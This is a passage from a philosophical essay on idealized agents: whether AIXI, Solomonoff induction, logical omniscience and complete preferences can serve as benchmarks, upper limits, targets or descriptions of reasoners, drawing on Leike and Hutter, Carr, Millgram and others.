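The argument also assumes that R lies outside S, which seems not to hold for some ideals. One commenter pointed out that Solomonoff's mixture is itself one of the distributions it averages over, which are those that a program can approximate from below with estimates that never decrease. *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (2011) calls a distribution in this class *universally dominant* if, for each other distribution in the class, it gives every sequence at least some fixed fraction of the probability that the other gives it. So not all of the mixture's rivals are weaker kinds of distribution than the mixture.

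That is true of the probabilities of whole sequences, but an agent needs the probability of the *next* digit, which we get by dividing the probability of the longer sequence by that of the shorter one. Both estimates can rise, and the ratio falls when the estimate for the shorter sequence rises, so the prediction can move in either direction. Leike and Hutter list these predictions as limit computable but not approachable from below or from above, so the rule for predicting still falls outside the class.

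The paper also shows that some universally dominant distributions are not versions of Solomonoff's prior. They predict about as well, so the prior predicts well because of its dominance, which other constructions can also have.

Reflective AIXI is a stronger counterexample, because it has the same computational power as the agents it considers. Nostalgebraist hadn't known about the results on reflective oracles and accepted that they were relevant. But those results explain only why reflective AIXI is a good design for something with an oracle. They can't explain why a particular robot is well or badly designed, and most people want a theory of embedded agents so that they can apply it to robots.

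### Is limit computability enough?

Leike and Hutter require an ideal to be limit computable because they want it to guide practical research, so their requirement applies to ideals used as targets. An ideal used as an upper limit doesn't need to be limit computable, since a proof that no agent can do better than the ideal holds whether or not any agent can approach it.

The condition may be too strict even for targets. Leike and Hutter mention that AIXI has inspired some impressive applications, citing the work on Monte Carlo AIXI, but AIXI in its original form isn't always limit computable. Researchers made use of it by borrowing parts of the design, which doesn't require a program that converges to the full design.

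The condition is also too weak, because convergence to a limit can be extremely slow. The simplest kind of Turing machine writes only 0s and 1s on a tape. If such a machine has five internal states and starts on a blank tape, it either stops within 47,176,870 steps or never stops. At least one machine with six states does stop, but only after more steps than a tower of fifteen 10s (10 to the power of 10 to the power of 10, and so on). The usual method for predicting whether a machine will stop is to guess "runs forever" until it stops, which gives the right answer in the limit. For this six-state machine, which has only twelve instructions, the guess would stay wrong for more steps than anything in the universe could compute.

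No program can always tell when a limit-computable agent's guesses have settled, so nobody can calculate in general how long to wait. The same is true of the prices in logical induction. A limit-computable agent need not come with any error bound, unlike the simple series for π, which converges slowly but always has an error smaller than the next term.

AIXI's method of learning, Solomonoff induction, is fast in another sense, in that it needs little data. Leike and Hutter note that if a predictor that knew the true environment would make E mistakes, Solomonoff induction makes at most about E plus a constant multiple of √E. If E is 10,000 and the constant is small, that means at most a few hundred extra mistakes. The bound doesn't limit the computation needed between one prediction and the next.

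So a target needs more than a limit. *What makes a theory of intelligence useful* proposes three further tests:

- Arbitrary choices in the definition shouldn't matter much. Solomonoff induction does well here, and AIXI does worse because it is so sensitive to the choice of reference machine.
- The agent should be able to learn from experience whatever the definition leaves open.
- A designer should be able to turn the definition into something that improves through many tiny adjustments, because nearly all successful machine learning works that way.

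The post expresses doubt that logical induction can pass the last test, and reports that Orseau and Ring's fully embedded agents have inspired no algorithms. The last test reflects what works today, so it may become outdated. But all three tests concern how someone would get from the definition to a program, which limit computability does not address.

### The machinist and the library book

Philosophers have had a similar argument about coherence, usually starting from the principle that "ought" implies "can". If nobody can have fully coherent credences, it seems odd to claim that everyone ought to. Some reply that coherence is a standard for judging people rather than a duty. That reply is open to the charge of irrelevance, because if everyone fails the standard, it doesn't distinguish a careful reader of evidence from a conspiracy theorist.

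In 1996 the philosopher Lyle Zynda compared coherence to the specification for a cylindrical part. No machinist will ever make a perfect cylinder, but the specification still matters because some parts are rounder than others, and a machinist who gets a better lathe ought to make rounder ones.

A standard that nothing meets exactly can still be used to compare things if we can measure how far each falls short. A machinist can measure that one part is out of round by 0.02 mm and another by 0.05 mm, and the rounder part runs more smoothly in the engine. De Bona and Staffel supplied a similar measure of how far credences are from coherence, along with part of the reason why a lower score is better. But no program can compute that distance for credences about the whole of arithmetic.

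Jennifer Carr gives a different defence in *Why Ideal Epistemology?*. Suppose Kerry ought to return a library book by six o'clock, when it is due. At 5:40 she is an hour away, and given that, she ought to return it tomorrow and pay the fine. Both claims are true, because "ought" refers to the best of the available options, and fewer options count as available in the second claim. On Carr's view, "you ought never to forget evidence" and "if you have forgotten some, your credences ought to fit what you remember" are related in the same way. No mental limits are held fixed in the ideal norm, and it applies to people even though they can't satisfy it.

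That answers the objection from "ought implies can", but not the objection that the ideal is irrelevant. The economist Amartya Sen raised the same worry about ideals of justice, noting that a hiker can compare the heights of two mountains without knowing which mountain is the tallest in the world. Carr replies that the standards for agents who fall short of the ideal depend partly on convention. Joseph-Louis Lagrange proved in 1770 that every whole number is the sum of four squares (7 is 4 + 1 + 1 + 1). If someone jumped straight from the axioms of arithmetic to this theorem, most people would call it a lucky guess, even though the step can never lead from truth to falsehood. Yet they accept inferring "it is raining" from "it is raining and cold" in a single step. No human community can adopt every valid step, so each settles on a manageable set, and other sets would have worked as well.

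People also excuse some limits and not others. They excuse forgetting but fault people for overrating their own driving, even though both are common and can improve with effort. Carr concludes that only the ideal is free of such arbitrary lines, so anyone who wants to know what rationality fundamentally is has to study that ideal.

This defence makes the ideal less useful as a benchmark. If convention settles the ranking of everything short of the ideal, the ideal alone doesn't determine which of two imperfect reasoners is better. Carr accepts this, and denies that the second-best option must be the one closest to the best.

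The ideal standard may also involve arbitrary choices. Carr tentatively suggests that different rules for learning from evidence can have an equal claim to being ideal. One person might need to see 23 black-nosed quokkas before being 80% sure that all quokkas have black noses, and another only 19. The choice of AIXI's reference machine seems to be arbitrary in the same way, but with much larger consequences. Logical omniscience requires no such choice once the logic is fixed, so Carr's defence fits it better than it fits AIXI.

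### Checking the ideal on bounded agents

In *Robustness and the Distinctive Properties of Epistemic Ideals* (2026), a reply to Carr, Daoust accepts the aim of finding robust norms but denies that studying ideal agents is enough. Daoust argues that researchers also have to confirm that their main results hold in other contexts, and that understanding even the fundamental nature of these norms requires tools from the study of limited reasoners.

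The check is worth making because some results about ideal agents don't hold for real ones. Jane was easier to exploit when she obeyed the Bayesian rule for conditional credences, and the argument for defecting throughout a repeated prisoner's dilemma fails for players with little memory. De Bona and Staffel's accuracy theorem does hold, because it is about people who start out incoherent. A theorem about ideal agents should therefore be treated as a hypothesis about real ones, which is often easy to test on a small example.

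People who use ideals to describe human thought usually treat them as models, which needn't be exactly true. The philosopher Daniel Greco argues, in a book reviewed in Thorstad's *Idealization in epistemology*, that every model simplifies, so a mismatch with reality is no objection unless the critic has a better model. Removing an unrealistic assumption can even add complexity. For example, game theorists often assume that everyone knows a fact, knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Stopping after a few levels seems more realistic, but by one common measure it makes the person's state of mind more complicated.

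Thorstad agrees about models in general but thinks that critics do have better ones in some areas. Bayesian models are popular in research on perception and memory but have done much less well at explaining how people monitor their own thinking. For example, people judge their own memory differently from other people's. This is hard to explain if they apply the same Bayesian reasoning to both, and easier to explain if a feeling of confidence accompanies their own memories. An unsatisfiable ideal can thus be a decent description in some areas and a poor one in others. That is acceptable for a model but not for a definition of agency, which has to cover every case it is meant to classify.

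### Millgram's case against any ideal

Millgram (2019), in *Bounded Agency*, thinks that philosophers should stop describing ideal agents altogether. He considers staying on track central to agency. A ball kicked across a car park may miss its target if the wind rises or children pick it up, whereas a person walking to their car will allow for the wind and walk around the children.

How well a way of making decisions works depends on the agent's environment. An agent with fixed goals has nothing to guide it when those goals stop making sense, like a social climber after a revolution has abolished the aristocracy. An agent that makes plans and sticks to them does well where life is predictable but badly in a failed state. An agent that does more of whatever feels good can find new goals in either place, but it is vulnerable to addictive drugs such as heroin. Heuristics also depend on the environment,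 since each gains speed by doing worse in some environments.

An ideal agent would therefore have to change its make-up as its surroundings changed. Millgram compares it to the hero of Woody Allen's film *Zelig*, who fits in everywhere. A person might fit into a hostile society out of fear and into an idealistic commune out of enthusiasm. If Zelig moves from one to the other and his motives change completely, it isn't clear in what sense he is still pursuing the same thing. Millgram concludes that we have no coherent idea of an endlessly adaptable agent, and recommends studying real agents one type at a time, as early botanists studied plants.

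AIXI is a difficult case for this argument. It can plan in one environment and seize opportunities in another without changing its design, because it pursues reward in both and has unlimited computation to work out how. So, at least in theory, an agent can be endlessly adaptable and still have a stable aim. Millgram could reply that this aim comes from outside the agent, and that hardly anybody has preferences orderly enough to be described by a utility function. That seems right about people, and it counts against AIXI as a description of them, but it doesn't make the mathematical ideal incoherent.

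### Matching the ideals to the uses

| Use | Logical omniscience | AIXI | Complete preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Yes, where the tester can find the answers | Rarely | Hardly, since a gap may not be a fault |
| Upper limit | Yes | Only on average over all environments | No |
| Target | In part | In simplified versions | Yes, but the benefit is doubtful |
| Explanation | No | Its planning, not its learning | No |
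| Description | Of some simple programs | No | Of many programs, probably not of people |

In the earlier example with two buttons and three presses, AIXI earns only 1 in environment A because it uses its first press to find out which environment it is in, while a program that always presses left earns 1½. AIXI has the highest average score for its reference machine, so no agent can beat that average, though some can beat AIXI in a particular environment. AIXI is also a poor benchmark. When the tester knows the test environment, the best possible score there is a better benchmark and is usually much easier to compute.

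Demski and Garrabrant use AIXI mainly to show what embedded agents lack. But they also feel that they really understand how Alexei, their example of an agent outside its environment, works, and they want to understand Emmy, their embedded agent, equally well. Researchers can hold their theories to that standard of understanding even if no agent approximates AIXI.

An agent that is indifferent between all options has complete preferences but may do nothing well, so completeness isn't an upper limit on anything. A person can easily complete their preferences by tossing a coin to fill each gap in their ranking, but it's hard to see what they gain. The usual answer is protection against bad trades. Someone who can't rank law against philosophy might give up law with an extra $1,000 for philosophy, then give up philosophy for law without the $1,000. Neither swap goes against their preferences,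 but they end up worse off than they started.

Completeness would prevent this, but so would a rule against accepting anything that ranks below an option already given up. With that rule, the person makes the first swap and refuses the second. Clifton argues more generally that arguments of this kind constrain how someone behaves, not how they decide, so a person can use imprecise probabilities and still avoid any strategy that is certain to do worse than some other strategy. An observer could describe the two career decisions with a single utility function that ranks philosophy above law, although the person never compared the two.
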